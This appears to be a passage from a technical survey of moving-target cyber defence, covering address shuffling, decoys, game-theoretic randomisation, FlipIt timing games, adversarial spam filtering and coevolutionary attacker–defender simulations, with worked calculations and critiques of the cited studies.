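Maleki and colleagues' first example is a single machine hidden among *N* network addresses. The attacker tries the addresses in order, and the defender moves the machine to a random address at unpredictable times. The capacity is about log₂(*λN*/*μ*), which they call "rather small" because *N* cannot exceed the number of unused addresses in the local network.

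With 65,536 addresses, the formula gives a security capacity of 16 bits if both sides act equally often, and 9.4 bits if the attacker acts 100 times as often as the defender. But a machine that never moves also has a capacity of at least 16 bits by the same definition, since *T* probes find it with probability *T*/65,536. The formula gives a lower figure for slow movement because it counts every step the attacker is in the winning state, and the attacker stays there longer when the defender moves slowly. Security capacity is therefore a poor measure of what movement adds in this case.

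The quantity *π* also measures how much of the time the attacker knows the machine's current address. If the attacker makes 100 probes for each of the defender's moves, this is only about 0.15 per cent. If the machine never moved, an attacker who found it would know its address permanently. Movement can therefore greatly shorten the attacker's hold on a target even if it hardly delays the first success. This helps against an attacker who needs continued access, but does little against one who can finish in a few seconds.

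Their second example has *K* hidden targets, and the attacker must know the locations of *k* of them at once. Each of the defender's moves relocates one target. The capacity is at least

*k* log₂[*λ*(*N* − *k* + 1) / (*μK*(*K* − *k* + 1))].

Suppose an attacker needs to find all four targets among 65,536 addresses. If the targets never move, a scan finds them all after about 52,430 probes on average and 65,536 at most. If one target moves for every probe, the capacity is at least 56 bits, so the attacker's chance of success within a million steps is below one in 60 billion. As with the four-byte key, the attacker must know several things at once.

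The guarantee is much weaker if the targets move slowly or the attacker needs to hit only some of them. With one move per thousand probes, it falls to about 16 bits, no better than for targets that never move. If the attacker needs to hit any four of eight targets, it falls from 56 bits to about 43, even with one move per probe. The guarantee applies to an attacker who tries new addresses at random, which Maleki and colleagues argue is close to the best strategy.

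They also considered layered defences, in which the attacker can work on a layer only while in the winning state of the layer before it. In a simulation with three identical small games, the attacker took 24.3 steps on average to win one game alone and 14,257 to win all three in layers. Their theorem greatly understates this difficulty, guaranteeing only about 8 bits for the layered game. The benefit depends on the attacker losing access to a layer whenever the defender moves the one before it. An attacker who has installed a separate way back in would not lose that access.

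### Shuffling the addresses of a whole network

Attackers often need only one vulnerable machine out of many. *Analysis of Network Address Shuffling as a Moving Target Defense* (2014), by Carroll and colleagues, models the attacker's chance of finding one using four parameters: the size of the network, the number of addresses scanned, the number of vulnerable machines and how often the defender shuffles the addresses. The analysis shows that shuffling is an acceptable defence if there are few vulnerable machines in a large address space, though it has drawbacks for legitimate users.

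A simple calculation shows why the number of vulnerable machines matters. Let *n* be the number of addresses, *v* the number of vulnerable machines and *a* the number of addresses the attacker scans. Without shuffling, the attacker finds at least one vulnerable machine with probability

1 − C(*n* − *v*, *a*)/C(*n*, *a*).

If the defender shuffles after every probe, the probability is

1 − (1 − *v*/*n*)^*a*.

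With one vulnerable machine among 65,536 addresses, a full scan is certain to find it if the addresses are not shuffled, and has about a 63 per cent chance if they are. With 100 vulnerable machines, scanning only 655 addresses gives the attacker a 63.4 per cent chance of success without shuffling and 63.2 per cent with it. Shuffling makes almost no difference in this case because the attacker usually succeeds long before ruling out many addresses.

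A large address space protects a machine from scanning whether or not the machine moves. Shuffling helps more clearly when the attacker has collected addresses in advance, and a single shuffle between the survey and the attack can do far more good than thousands during a blind scan. *Network Address Space Randomization Against Worms* (2005) was a response to hit-list worms, which attack addresses collected this way, and cites estimates that they could infect a million machines in less than two seconds. If no machine has moved, nearly every address on the list works. After one complete shuffle, each address leads to a vulnerable machine with probability *v*/*n*, or about 0.15 per cent in the example with 100 vulnerable machines.

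### Hiding a machine among decoys

*Effectiveness of IP Address Randomization in Decoy-Based Moving Target Defense*, by Clark, Sun and Poovendran, models a network made up mostly of decoys. Many virtual decoys share one physical computer, so they tend to respond more slowly than a real machine. The attacker sends repeated messages to each address, times the responses and updates the probability that the machine is real. The attacker's best strategy is to stop when this probability rises above an upper threshold or falls below a lower one. The defender changes every address at once, because an address that stayed the same while others changed would reveal the real machine.

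In the simulations, one real machine with an average response time of 100 milliseconds was hidden among 99 decoys with average times between 120 and 200 milliseconds. When the decoys averaged 120 milliseconds, the attacker needed about 14 seconds to classify each machine. The attacker identified slower decoys in less time. An attacker who gave up after any response longer than 500 milliseconds saved time but made more mistakes.

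Because changing the addresses disconnects legitimate users, Clark and colleagues chose the time of the next change, *R*, to minimise the expected value of

*D(R)* + *βY(R)*,

where *D(R)* is the probability that the attacker has found the real machine by then, *Y(R)* is the number of open connections and *β* is the weight given to each dropped connection. If *β* is 0.05, dropping one connection is as bad as a rise of five percentage points in the chance of discovery.

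The defender should change the addresses whenever no connections are open. While connections are open, waiting lets them finish but also gives the attacker time to scan more machines. With *n* machines, the defender should keep waiting if the attacker scans fewer than *nβ*(*ω* − *λ*) machines per second, where *λ* is now the rate at which connections open and *ω* the rate at which they close. In the simulations, one connection opened and 1.1 closed per second. With 100 machines and *β* = 0.05, the defender should wait for all connections to close if the attacker scans fewer than one machine every two seconds.

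More decoys made it easier to choose when to change addresses. At the fastest scanning rate, the attacker's chance of finding the real machine before the addresses changed was 0.1 with 1,000 machines and 0.01 with 10,000, and the defender could wait to change them until no connections were open. Waiting preserves connections, but running the decoys takes computing resources.

Clark and colleagues are inconsistent about what the defender should do once the attacker has scanned every machine. They state in their theorem that the defender should change addresses immediately, but in part of the proof they argue that the defender should wait for connections to finish, because the attacker can't become any more likely to find the real machine. Waiting makes sense only because their model includes whether the attacker finds the real machine but not how long the attacker can then use its address.

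### How the assumptions affect the results

The calculations are exact, but only for attackers and defences that fit their assumptions, one of which is that each draw is independent of earlier ones. Suppose a defence moves among three platforms and never stays on the same one twice in a row. An attacker who guesses one platform and fails knows that the defence will move there next with probability 1/2, instead of 1/3. Repeating the same guess then takes 2.33 attempts on average, compared with 3 for independent draws. If the defence never moved, trying each platform in turn would take 2. The rule against repeats therefore loses two-thirds of the benefit that independent draws have over a fixed platform.

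The guessing calculations also assume that the attacker learns about the secret only from wrong guesses. A bug that reveals the key in one response reduces *N* possibilities to one, and published attacks have used such leaks. The decoy model leaves out attackers who can look up the real machine's new address the way legitimate users do.

The value of a schedule also depends on how long the attack takes. If the defender changes the key every hour and an attack needs the same key for a tenth of a second, a change will interrupt about one in 36,000 attacks that start at random moments. A fixed hourly change stops every attack that needs the same key for more than an hour. If the changes come at unpredictable times, on average once an hour, a three-hour attack succeeds about 5 per cent of the time, and an attacker who makes 14 independent attempts has roughly an even chance of succeeding at least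 once. When attacks start at random moments, the fixed schedule protects better against attacks of any length. A half-hour attack, for example, succeeds 50 per cent of the time against fixed changes and about 61 per cent against random ones. But an attacker who knows the fixed schedule can start a half-hour attack just after a change and always succeed. Against that attacker, random timing is better for attacks shorter than an hour and worse for longer ones, so a defender who does not know the length of the attack cannot tell which schedule is better.

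Many of the models also consider only one vulnerability or one route into the system. *A Framework for Moving Target Defense* points out that most techniques protect against only a narrow subset of attacks, so a calculation for one technique is little guide to the security of the whole system. Mitchell (2016), in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, included the number of configurations and the probability that the attacker has an exploit for each one. If that probability is 10 per cent, independently for each configuration, an attacker facing ten configurations has about a 65 per cent chance of having an exploit for at least one of them, compared with 10 per cent for a single fixed configuration. Mitchell's attacker can pause and resume, and could therefore wait for a vulnerable configuration to appear.

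The rates *λ* and *μ* are fixed in these models, but a real attacker may respond to faster movement by probing faster or choosing another target. The defender's best schedule then depends on the attacker's response, so finding it is a game-theory problem.

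## Game-theoretic models of when and what to change

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. A modeller lists the attacker's and defender's options and assigns each side a payoff for every combination. The modeller then often looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own.

### Why a defender should randomise

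Suppose a defender can run a system in configuration A or B, and an attacker has one chance to use exploit *a* or exploit *b*. The exploits succeed with these probabilities:

| | Configuration A | Configuration B |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit *a* | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Exploit *b* | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If the defender always runs A, the attacker uses *a* and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If the defender always runs B, the attacker uses *b* and succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

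Now suppose the defender runs A with probability *p*, and the attacker knows *p* but not the current configuration. The chances of success are

exploit *a*: 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*

exploit *b*: 0.1*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.6 − 0.5*p*.

The attacker will use whichever is higher. The first rises with *p* and the second falls, so the higher of the two is lowest where they are equal:

0.2 + 0.6*p* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*, which gives *p* = 4/11, or about 36 per cent.

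Either exploit then succeeds about 42 per cent of the time. The defender can't get this rate any lower, because an attacker who uses *a* with probability 5/11 succeeds 42 per cent of the time against either configuration. An even split between A and B would be worse, since exploit *a* would succeed half the time.

The mixture works only if the attacker must choose an exploit without knowing the configuration. An attacker who can identify the configuration first will use *a* against A and *b* against B, and succeed 67 per cent of the time. The defender would then do better to run B permanently.

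### When the attacker sees the mixture first

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it before replying. In security models the defender usually commits first. The attacker may watch the system for months and learn that it runs configuration A 36 per cent of the time, but can't predict the next random choice. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if its design is public, where the design here is the set of probabilities.

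Committing first makes no difference in the example above, because the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss. It can help the defender when the two sides value outcomes differently. Suppose that using exploit *a* reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.1, perhaps because the exploit is rare and the defender may discover it. If the defender runs A 45 per cent of the time, *a* succeeds with probability 0.47, giving the attacker an expected payoff of 0.37. Exploit *b* gives 0.375, so the attacker chooses *b* and the defender loses 0.375 on average. If both sides chose simultaneously, the attacker would sometimes use *a* in equilibrium, and the defender would still lose 0.42 on average.

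The order of moves is therefore an assumption that needs justification. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security* (2020) describes a 2012 model of spam filtering in which the two sides move simultaneously, each without knowing the other's choice.

A Bayesian Stackelberg game adds uncertainty about who the attacker is. The defender assigns a probability to each type of attacker, works out how each type would respond to a given mixture, and chooses the mixture with the lowest average loss. Suppose both exploits are free again, but a quarter of attackers have only *a* and the rest have only *b*. The defender should then always run A, for an average loss of 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275. If more than 5/11 of attackers, about 45 per cent, had exploit *a*, the defender should always run B instead. Mixing A and B can help only if some attackers have both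 exploits. A defender who always runs A and is wrong about the attackers could lose as much as 0.8.

### A filter that anticipates the spammer

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who edits messages to get past it. They started with naive Bayes, then the standard kind of spam filter. It gives each word a score,

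ln [*P*(word | spam) / *P*(word | legitimate)],

which is positive for words more common in spam and negative for words more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold.

The spammer in this game knows all the scores and looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. The spammer makes the changes if they cost less than getting the message through is worth, and otherwise sends the message as it is.

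The improved filter works backwards from this plan. When a message *x′* arrives, the filter considers every original message *x* that the spammer would have turned into exactly *x′*, and adds up their probabilities:

*P*_A(*x′* | spam) = Σ *P*(*x* | spam), summed over all *x* with *A*(*x*) = *x′*,

where *A* is the spammer's editing rule. A message that looks barely legitimate, and would look like spam without two or three harmless words, now becomes suspicious.

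Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. They made each successful spam message worth 20 to the spammer and charged 1 for each word added or replaced, or 0.1 for each character in a version where length mattered. These are the results when wrongly blocking a legitimate message cost the filter ten times as much as missing a spam message:

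| Spammer's changes | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the anticipating filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 of 481 | Not reported |
| Adding up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The anticipating filter wrongly blocked at most one legitimate message in each case. But it had a large advantage, because the simulated spammer followed exactly the plan the filter was built to anticipate and acted as if the filter were still ordinary naive Bayes.

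The formula fails against spammers who depart from that plan. It checks only for messages that could have been produced by the easiest edit that gets past the filter. A spammer can add a few more harmless words, so that the total would stay below the threshold even if any one of the added words were removed. The filter then treats the message as unedited and lets it through.

A spammer can also get past the filter by sending spam undisguised. The formula gives zero probability to obvious spam that the spammer could have disguised but did not. In the word-adding test the spammer could disguise every message, so the anticipating filter would pass all 387 undisguised spam messages that the ordinary filter caught. Dalvi and colleagues noted only the benefit, that the filter wrongly blocks fewer legitimate messages. A static attack set of old spam would defeat this filter, even though it was designed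 for a more capable opponent.

They did not solve for an equilibrium, which they considered generally intractable. Even ten yes-or-no features allow 2¹⁰ possible messages and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible filters. They studied one move by each side and then, more briefly, a repeated game in which the spammer kept relearning the filter as if it were naive Bayes. In the repeated game, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The spammer added the most legitimate-looking words, which made those words signs of spam in the next round. The spammer then dropped them, and they began to look legitimate again.

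Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer has perfect knowledge. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and studied how an attacker could reverse-engineer a filter. Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that the spammer cannot tamper with the messages used to train the filter. Nelson demonstrated attacks in which the spammer does this by sending emails full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block legitimate mail and its owner turns it off.

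### FlipIt and the timing of moves

A defender often doesn't know whether an attacker has already taken over a system. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) modelled this in *FlipIt* as a contest for a single resource, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a whole server. Three of the four researchers worked at the security company RSA. *FlipThem*, a later extension of the model to several resources, notes that RSA was itself the victim of a targeted attack in 2011.

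Either player can seize the resource at any time by paying a fixed cost, and learns who held it only by moving. Each player's payoff is

share of time in control − (cost per move × moves per unit of time).

Suppose reinstalling a server costs the defender as much as one hour of control is worth, and breaking in costs the attacker five hours' worth. The defender reinstalls every ten hours, and the attacker moves less often, without knowing when the next reinstallation is due. An attack comes on average halfway between two reinstallations, so the attacker holds the server for an average of five hours and breaks even. If the defender reinstalls slightly more often, the attacker would lose by attacking and does best to stay out. The defender then has control all the time and spends about a tenth of the value of that control on reinstalling. Van Dijk and colleagues recommend moving fast enough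 to drive the attacker out, but only for defenders whose moves cost much less than the attacker's.

Whether the timing should be regular depends on what the attacker learns during the game. Van Dijk and colleagues compared strategies that draw each interval independently from the same distribution. If neither side gets feedback, a periodic strategy with a random starting point beats all others with the same average rate. Irregular timing is worse because an attack at a random moment is more likely to fall in a long interval than a short one. If the defender reinstalls every ten hours, each attack gives the attacker five hours of control on average. If the intervals instead follow an exponential distribution with a mean of ten hours, the attacker gets ten hours on average, because the expected wait for the next reinstallation is ten hours however long ago the last one was.

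The result reverses if the attacker learns when the defender last moved. Against a periodic defender, such an attacker can break in just after each reinstallation and keep the server for almost the whole ten hours. With exponential timing, knowing when the defender last moved doesn't help the attacker predict the next move. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that the attacker's best reply is then to ignore this information and move periodically. In the example, the attacker would move about every 17 hours and control the server 48 per cent of the time.

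In their experiments, adding a fixed delay to the exponentially distributed wait after each move worked better for the defender than exponential timing alone. They did not determine which schedule is best against this attacker.

Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied FlipIt to password resets, key rotation, refreshing virtual machines and auditing cloud services. These actions resemble FlipIt moves to different degrees. In the game, each move restores full control and every attack costs the same. But reinstalling a server from the same image also reinstalls its vulnerabilities, so an attacker who has broken in once can often break in again with little effort. A moving-target defence that also changes the software may keep the cost of later attacks high, as the drop-out strategy requires.

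### Predicting attackers and being hard to predict

Richard Colbaugh and Kristin Glass, working at Sandia National Laboratories, looked for patterns in how attackers adapt. In one approach the defender predicts the attacker's next change, and in the other the defender makes its filter harder to predict.

Colbaugh, Glass and Zage (2013), in *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense*, first checked whether attackers adapt in a regular way. They took two spam, two phishing and two malware datasets spanning extended periods, and followed the five most significant features in each. In 28 of the 30 cases, the feature's value in malicious examples moved towards its value in harmless ones. They called these changes "rational". The result supports predicting the direction of change, but it is no evidence that attackers choose the best change available, and it doesn't show how far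 they will go.

Their game models how attackers transform existing attacks, using the reduced set of features that the filter measures, because they considered it too difficult to model how attackers write spam from scratch. They then train the filter to detect both current attacks and the predicted changes. *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer, 2012) reported that such a filter coped better with completely new attacks than standard defences did and needed much less retraining.

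An earlier version relied on analysts to name the likely next type of attack. In *Proactive Defense for Evolving Cyber Threats*, Colbaugh and Glass modelled attacks as a slow process that switches between types of attack and a fast one that generates individual examples. They trained on real examples plus artificial ones of the expected type, and reported better results than standard methods on Ling-Spam. They also tested whether knowledge of one kind of network attack helps to detect another. Their method combined 50 labelled connections from a related detection task with 2 to 60 from the task of interest. It was more accurate than a standard classifier, especially with few examples of the new attack.

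Colbaugh and colleagues built a moving-target spam filter by dividing the features at random into several groups, training a separate filter on each group and switching between the filters. Each filter ignores most of the available information, so it may be less accurate than a single filter trained on all the features, but a spammer doesn't know which features currently matter.

Switching at random among several weaker filters can catch more spam than using one stronger filter, if enough spammers adapt. Suppose a single filter catches 97 per cent of ordinary spam but only 30 per cent of spam adapted to it. Three smaller filters each catch 90 per cent of ordinary spam and 30 per cent of spam adapted to that filter. If the defender switches among the three at random, spam adapted to one of them is caught (90 + 90 + 30)/3 = 70 per cent of the time. Switching then catches more spam overall once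 more than about 15 per cent of spam is adapted. The advantage disappears if spammers can make changes that defeat all three filters at once.

*Moving target defense for adaptive adversaries* (Colbaugh and Glass, 2013) reported that the switching filters outperformed standard static methods in two case studies. Their 2013 presentation with Zage describes tests of the approach against strong attacks on spam filters and malware detectors. It also includes a theorem that uniform random switching is optimal if the attacker adapts well or the filters are all equally good, and nearly optimal if these conditions hold approximately. This result depends on how their model represents adaptation. In the two-configuration game the attacker replies perfectly, yet splitting time evenly between the configurations is worse than running A 36 per cent of the time.

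### Schedulers that learn by playing

A game becomes difficult to solve exactly when it has many steps and the defender sees only some of the attacker's actions. In reinforcement learning, a program plays a simulated game repeatedly and adjusts its strategy to earn higher rewards. In 2020, Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka applied this method to a contest over a group of servers, and Sengupta and Kambhampati used it to learn movement strategies for Bayesian Stackelberg games with many steps.

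*Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (Datar and Dujardin, 2025) studies when to reimage a system, that is, restore it to its original state. Each side scores 1 for every time step in which it controls the system. Each reimaging lowers the defender's score, and each probe lowers the attacker's. The attacker always knows who is in control, while the defender notices only some of the probes and uses them to estimate the probability that the attacker has taken over.

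They proved that the defender's best strategy is to reimage whenever this probability exceeds a threshold, so the program has to learn only one number for the defender. The attacker's strategy also has a threshold. The program improves one side's threshold while holding the other's fixed, then switches sides, and repeats until neither threshold changes.

In the simulations, the defender generally tolerated a higher probability of compromise as the cost of reimaging rose. With a probe cost of 0.05, the attacker never probed when the reimaging cost was very low, as in FlipIt's drop-out result. Raising the probe cost to 0.1 kept the attacker out over a wider range of reimaging costs.

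Datar and Dujardin did not compare the learned strategy with any other scheduler, such as a timer that reimages equally often, so their simulations show how the thresholds depend on costs but not how much security the learning adds. They describe an attacker whose chance of success rises with each probe, but the equations they solve give every probe the same chance, 1 − e^(−*α*), where *α* is a constant. The solved game therefore omits how the attacker accumulates knowledge, which is the process moving-target defence is meant to interrupt.

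Simulation is common in this field. A table of earlier security games in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) lists mostly simulations and mathematical analyses. One exception is a 2021 study by Aydeger and others that used a testbed for a game about denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic.

### Payoffs, real attackers and wrong estimates

Modellers often choose the payoffs in these models. Dalvi and colleagues decided that a delivered spam message was worth 20 added words, and Datar and Dujardin tried a range of costs. Defenders of real networks can draw on public data such as the National Vulnerability Database and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of known flaws. Sengupta and colleagues describe both as sources of knowledge for such models. But a severity score does not measure the probability that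 a particular attacker has a working exploit, and a flaw that only the attacker knows about has no score.

Attackers may not reply as the equilibrium predicts, and Dalvi and colleagues considered optimal play by spammers "highly unrealistic". How much this matters depends on the game. In the original two-configuration example, the 36 per cent mixture limits any attacker with those two exploits to 42 per cent, whichever they choose. With the Stackelberg mixture, the defender loses 0.375 only if the attacker avoids exploit *a* because of its cost. An attacker who doesn't care about the cost will use *a*, and the defender will lose 0.47, more than with the 36 per cent mixture.

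Some modellers have tried to represent attackers more realistically. The 2025 table includes a game about drone operations that uses prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge risks. Sandia National Laboratories' *Using Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (2016) proposed asking people with red-teaming experience (attacking systems with their owners' consent) to try to evade an intrusion detector, then modelling the attacker on their behaviour.

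Wrong estimates can remove the benefit of movement even when the attacker behaves as expected. Suppose exploit *a* succeeds against configuration B with probability 0.5, but the defender believes the probability is 0.2 and so runs A 36 per cent of the time. The attacker then succeeds with probability 0.8 × 4/11 + 0.5 × 7/11, or about 0.61, slightly more than the 0.6 possible if the defender always ran B. With the correct estimate, the defender would run A only 12.5 per cent of the time, and the attacker would succeed with probability of about 0.54.

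Both the defender and the attacker can revise such estimates during the contest. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (2024) presents a method in which each player starts with a model of the game that may be wrong, updates it from observations and plans a few steps ahead. In one example, an attacker has learned a correct model of a system, but the model becomes wrong when the defender changes the configuration. How long the defender benefits then depends on how quickly the attacker learns the new configuration.

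## Simulations in which attackers and defenders evolve together

When a game has too many strategies to solve exactly, some researchers search for good ones with a competitive coevolutionary algorithm. The algorithm keeps a population of attacks and a population of defences, and scores each member on its contests with the other population. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, trace the method to Hillis, who in 1990 evolved procedures for sorting numbers together with lists that became harder to sort as the procedures improved.

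### How the algorithm works

*Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. A program starts with random attacks and defences and plays them against each other. Each attack gets a fitness score based on its results, such as its average or worst result. The program then copies high-scoring attacks and discards low-scoring ones (selection). Next, it varies the copies by changing them at random (mutation) or combining parts of two attacks (crossover). The defences go through the same steps, and the cycle repeats.

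The two populations can evolve in turns, so that the defences face attacks that have already changed, or at the same time, after the same round of contests. With 30 attacks and 30 defences, testing every attack against every defence takes 900 contests per generation. Testing each attack against a single defence takes only 30, but an attack may then score well just because it faced a weak defence.

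In a small example, a system has four services, A to D. Each defence hardens two services, and each attack carries exploits for two. An exploit earns the attack a point if its target service is not hardened, and otherwise earns the defence a point. Each population has three members, and every attack plays every defence. In each generation, a mutated copy of the best member replaces the worst, with ties broken at random. The attacks change first, and the defences then play the new attacks.

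| Generation | Attacks (points) | Change | Defences (points) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB (1), AC (2), CD (5) | BD replaces AB | AB (2), AB (2), AC (3) | CD replaces one AB |
| 2 | AC (2), BD (4), CD (3) | AB replaces AC | AB (3), AC (2), CD (3) | BD replaces AC |

Attack CD does best at first because no defence hardens D. The same attack scores 3 points in the second generation, down from 5, because one defence now hardens both of its targets. Mutation also brings back attack AB, which selection had just removed. AB scored 1 point against the original defences but would score 3 against the new ones.

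### Attackers against a defender who switches operating systems

In some security studies only the attackers evolve. *Strategic Evolution of Adversaries Against Temporal Platform Diversity Active Cyber Defenses* (Winterrose and Carter, 2014) simulates a defender who switches between two operating systems on a fixed schedule. A game lasts 365 matches. In each match the attacker sees which system is running and puts one unit of work into an exploit for either system. An exploit takes about 100 units on average.

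Each attacker is a finite-state machine with up to 16 states. The attacker's current state determines which exploit it works on, and the operating system it has just seen determines its next state. The attackers evolved for 100 generations.

When the defender ran A for 182 matches and then B for 183, the attackers learned to ignore A and work on B from the start, so their exploit was ready before the switch. Choosing the order at random hardly helped the defender, because the attackers learned to infer the rest of the schedule from the first match. Winterrose and Carter compared this with the effect of a leaked address on address-space randomisation.

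The attackers did worse when the defender alternated or chose at random in every match. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because the simulation deducted points each time an attacker's machine changed state, and frequent switching tends to cause more state changes.

*Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (Winterrose, Carter and colleagues, 2014) describes a simulation with five operating systems and 30 evolving attackers. An exploit took about 25 matches to develop and always worked on its target. Its probability of working on another system equalled the similarity between that system's code and the target's. This was 0.87 for the Linux systems Fedora and Gentoo, but below 0.04 for FreeBSD and any of the others. Attackers scored only after three successful matches in a row, which represented the time they needed to steal data.

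The defender followed one of two schedules. Under the random schedule, it chose among all five systems but never used the same one twice in a row. Under the other, it rotated through Fedora, Debian and FreeBSD to make successive systems as different as possible.

Attackers put most work into FreeBSD against the rotation, because it appeared in every run of three matches, but mostly neglected it against the random schedule. The chance of three successive matches without FreeBSD under the random schedule is 4/5 × 3/4 × 3/4, or 45 per cent, so exploits for Linux were often sufficient.

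In games of 75 matches, the rotation protected the defender better than the random schedule. The two performed similarly in games of 100 matches, and the random schedule was better in games of 125. This pattern arises because three exploits take about 75 matches to develop, and an attacker who has all three beats the rotation every time. With only the Fedora and Debian exploits, the attacker gets past FreeBSD about 7 per cent of the time, if the two exploits' chances are independent.

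These results partly reconcile two conflicting recommendations. Colbaugh and Glass (2012), in *Predictability-oriented defense against adaptive adversaries*, found that switching uniformly at random among spam filters was best, as Winterrose and colleagues report. Carter, Okhravi and Riordan (2014), in *Quantitative Analysis of Active Cyber Defenses Based on Temporal Platform Diversity*, favoured rotating dissimilar platforms. A spam message has to get through only once, whereas Carter and colleagues' attacker had to keep control through several switches and could reuse exploits on similar systems. The simulations with evolved attackers show that, even when the attacker must keep control, the better schedule depends on how long the contest continues.

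The random schedule used five systems and the rotation only three, so the random schedule's advantage in long games may come from the two extra systems rather than from its unpredictability. Choosing at random among the same three systems would have separated the two effects.

### Evolving both sides of a network

O'Reilly and Hemberg (2018), in *An Artificial Coevolutionary Framework for Adversarial AI*, let both sides adapt. One part of their framework evolves the populations, and another runs each attack against each defence in a simulated or emulated network. They applied it to three problems:

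- An attacker disables servers for a time, and the defender chooses among three ways of routing traffic around them.
- Malware spreads through a network divided into isolated segments. The attacker sets the strength, duration and number of attacks, while the defender decides where to put important devices and how sensitive the monitoring should be.
- An intruder scans a network for real machines, and the defender arranges subnetworks and decoys to detect the scan. This version runs a real scanning tool, Nmap, on an emulated network.

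O'Reilly and Hemberg reported finding some configurations that made scans significantly easier to detect and others that helped the scanner hide. They gave no figures for the size of either effect, so the work is better evidence that the method can run on realistic software than that any particular defence works.

*What Is Your MOVE* (Knezevic, Picek and colleagues, 2020) reports results for a simulator called MOVE. The attacker starts on one machine inside a network and can scan others or try exploits on them. The defender can add or remove decoys, connections and software, and move services to different ports, but must leave the machines that carry normal traffic in place. Each side has a limited budget for its actions.

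A strategy in MOVE is a short list of numbers from 0 to 100, seven for an attacker and nine for a defender, that set how often to choose each action. Both populations had 30 members and evolved for 150 generations, and each contest consisted of five games. The table gives the average number of successful exploits per contest:

| Maximum network size | Evolving attackers, one fixed defence | One fixed attacker, evolving defences | Both evolving |
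|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.23 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 500 | 4.23 | 0.79 | 1.29 |
| 1,000 | 6.10 | 0.94 | 1.78 |

The table's last column divides the published figures (12.70, 38.73 and 53.50) by 30, because each is an attacker's total against all 30 defences. Knezevic and colleagues noted that attackers scored highest when both sides evolved, but this is true only of the totals. Per opponent, attackers did much worse than against a fixed defence. The defences may have improved, but these attackers also had to cope with 30 different opponents instead of specialising against one.

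The defenders' scores are a poor measure of security. MOVE rewards a defender for changing the network and subtracts the number of successful exploits divided by the maximum network size. If the maximum is 1,000 machines, ten successful exploits lower the score by only 0.01, while each of the three measures of change runs from 0 to 1. Evolution will therefore favour defences that rearrange the network a lot, whether or not this stops attacks.

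### How coevolution fails

Coevolving populations can keep changing without getting better. One reason is that they can cycle through the same strategies. If attackers concentrate on Linux, defenders benefit from moving to FreeBSD. Attackers then develop FreeBSD exploits, the defenders return to Linux, and the attackers follow. Each change helps against the current opponent, but after four changes both sides are back where they started. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, call cycling the most common outcome of such experiments. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) uses the term "mediocre stable state" for a cycle through a limited set of solutions.

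Disengagement occurs when one side wins every contest. All its members then have the same perfect score and all their opponents score zero, so selection cannot favour any member of either population over the rest. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge demonstrated this with a game in which each player is a string of 100 ones and zeros, and the string with more ones wins. When the mutation rules were the same for both populations, both reached 100 ones. They then made mutations produce a one 75 per cent of the time in one population and 25 per cent in the other. Both populations reached about 50 ones by generation 150, but the favoured one then moved far enough ahead to win every contest. After that, both changed only by chance, and the favoured population drifted to about 75 ones and the other to about 25.

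Security simulations may be especially prone to disengagement because attackers and defenders are often unevenly matched. If every attack in the population can exploit a flaw that no available defence covers, all the defences score zero, and the program cannot use their scores to select the ones closest to a solution.

A population can also overspecialise, becoming good against its current opponents but poor against others. The attackers that evolved against the three-system rotation put much of their effort into FreeBSD, which would have been a bad choice against the random schedule.

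Fitness scores can hide all these problems because they are relative to the opponents faced. A constant score may mean that neither side is improving or that both are improving equally fast, and a rising score may mean only that the opponents have become worse.

### Keeping the contests useful

In 1997, Rosin and Belew introduced the "hall of fame", an archive of the best member of each generation, which later generations must also compete against. This makes populations less likely to lose the ability to beat old strategies, but it requires more contests as the archive grows. It also doesn't guarantee success against new opponents. Simione and Nolfi cite an experiment with predator and prey robots in which the hall of fame produced less effective robots than the plain algorithm.

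Another remedy is to keep the opponents varied. A program can place individuals on a grid where they compete only with neighbours, so different strategies survive in different places. Simione and Nolfi grouped opponents by which strategies worked against them and chose the best from each group. They trained 10 robots at a time against 10 opponents, then tested the robots against all 80 opponents and discarded any that had improved only against the 10 used in training.

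Changing the selection rule can prevent disengagement. With the "reduced virulence" method, an individual that wins a share *x* of its contests has fitness

*f(x)* = 2*x*/*v* − *x*²/*v*²,

where *v* is between 0.5 and 1. When *v* is 1, winning every contest gives the highest fitness. When *v* is 0.5, winning half gives the highest fitness and winning all of them gives zero. The stronger side then produces opponents that the weaker side can learn from. A researcher looking for the most dangerous attack would have to save the unbeatable ones separately, since this rule removes them.

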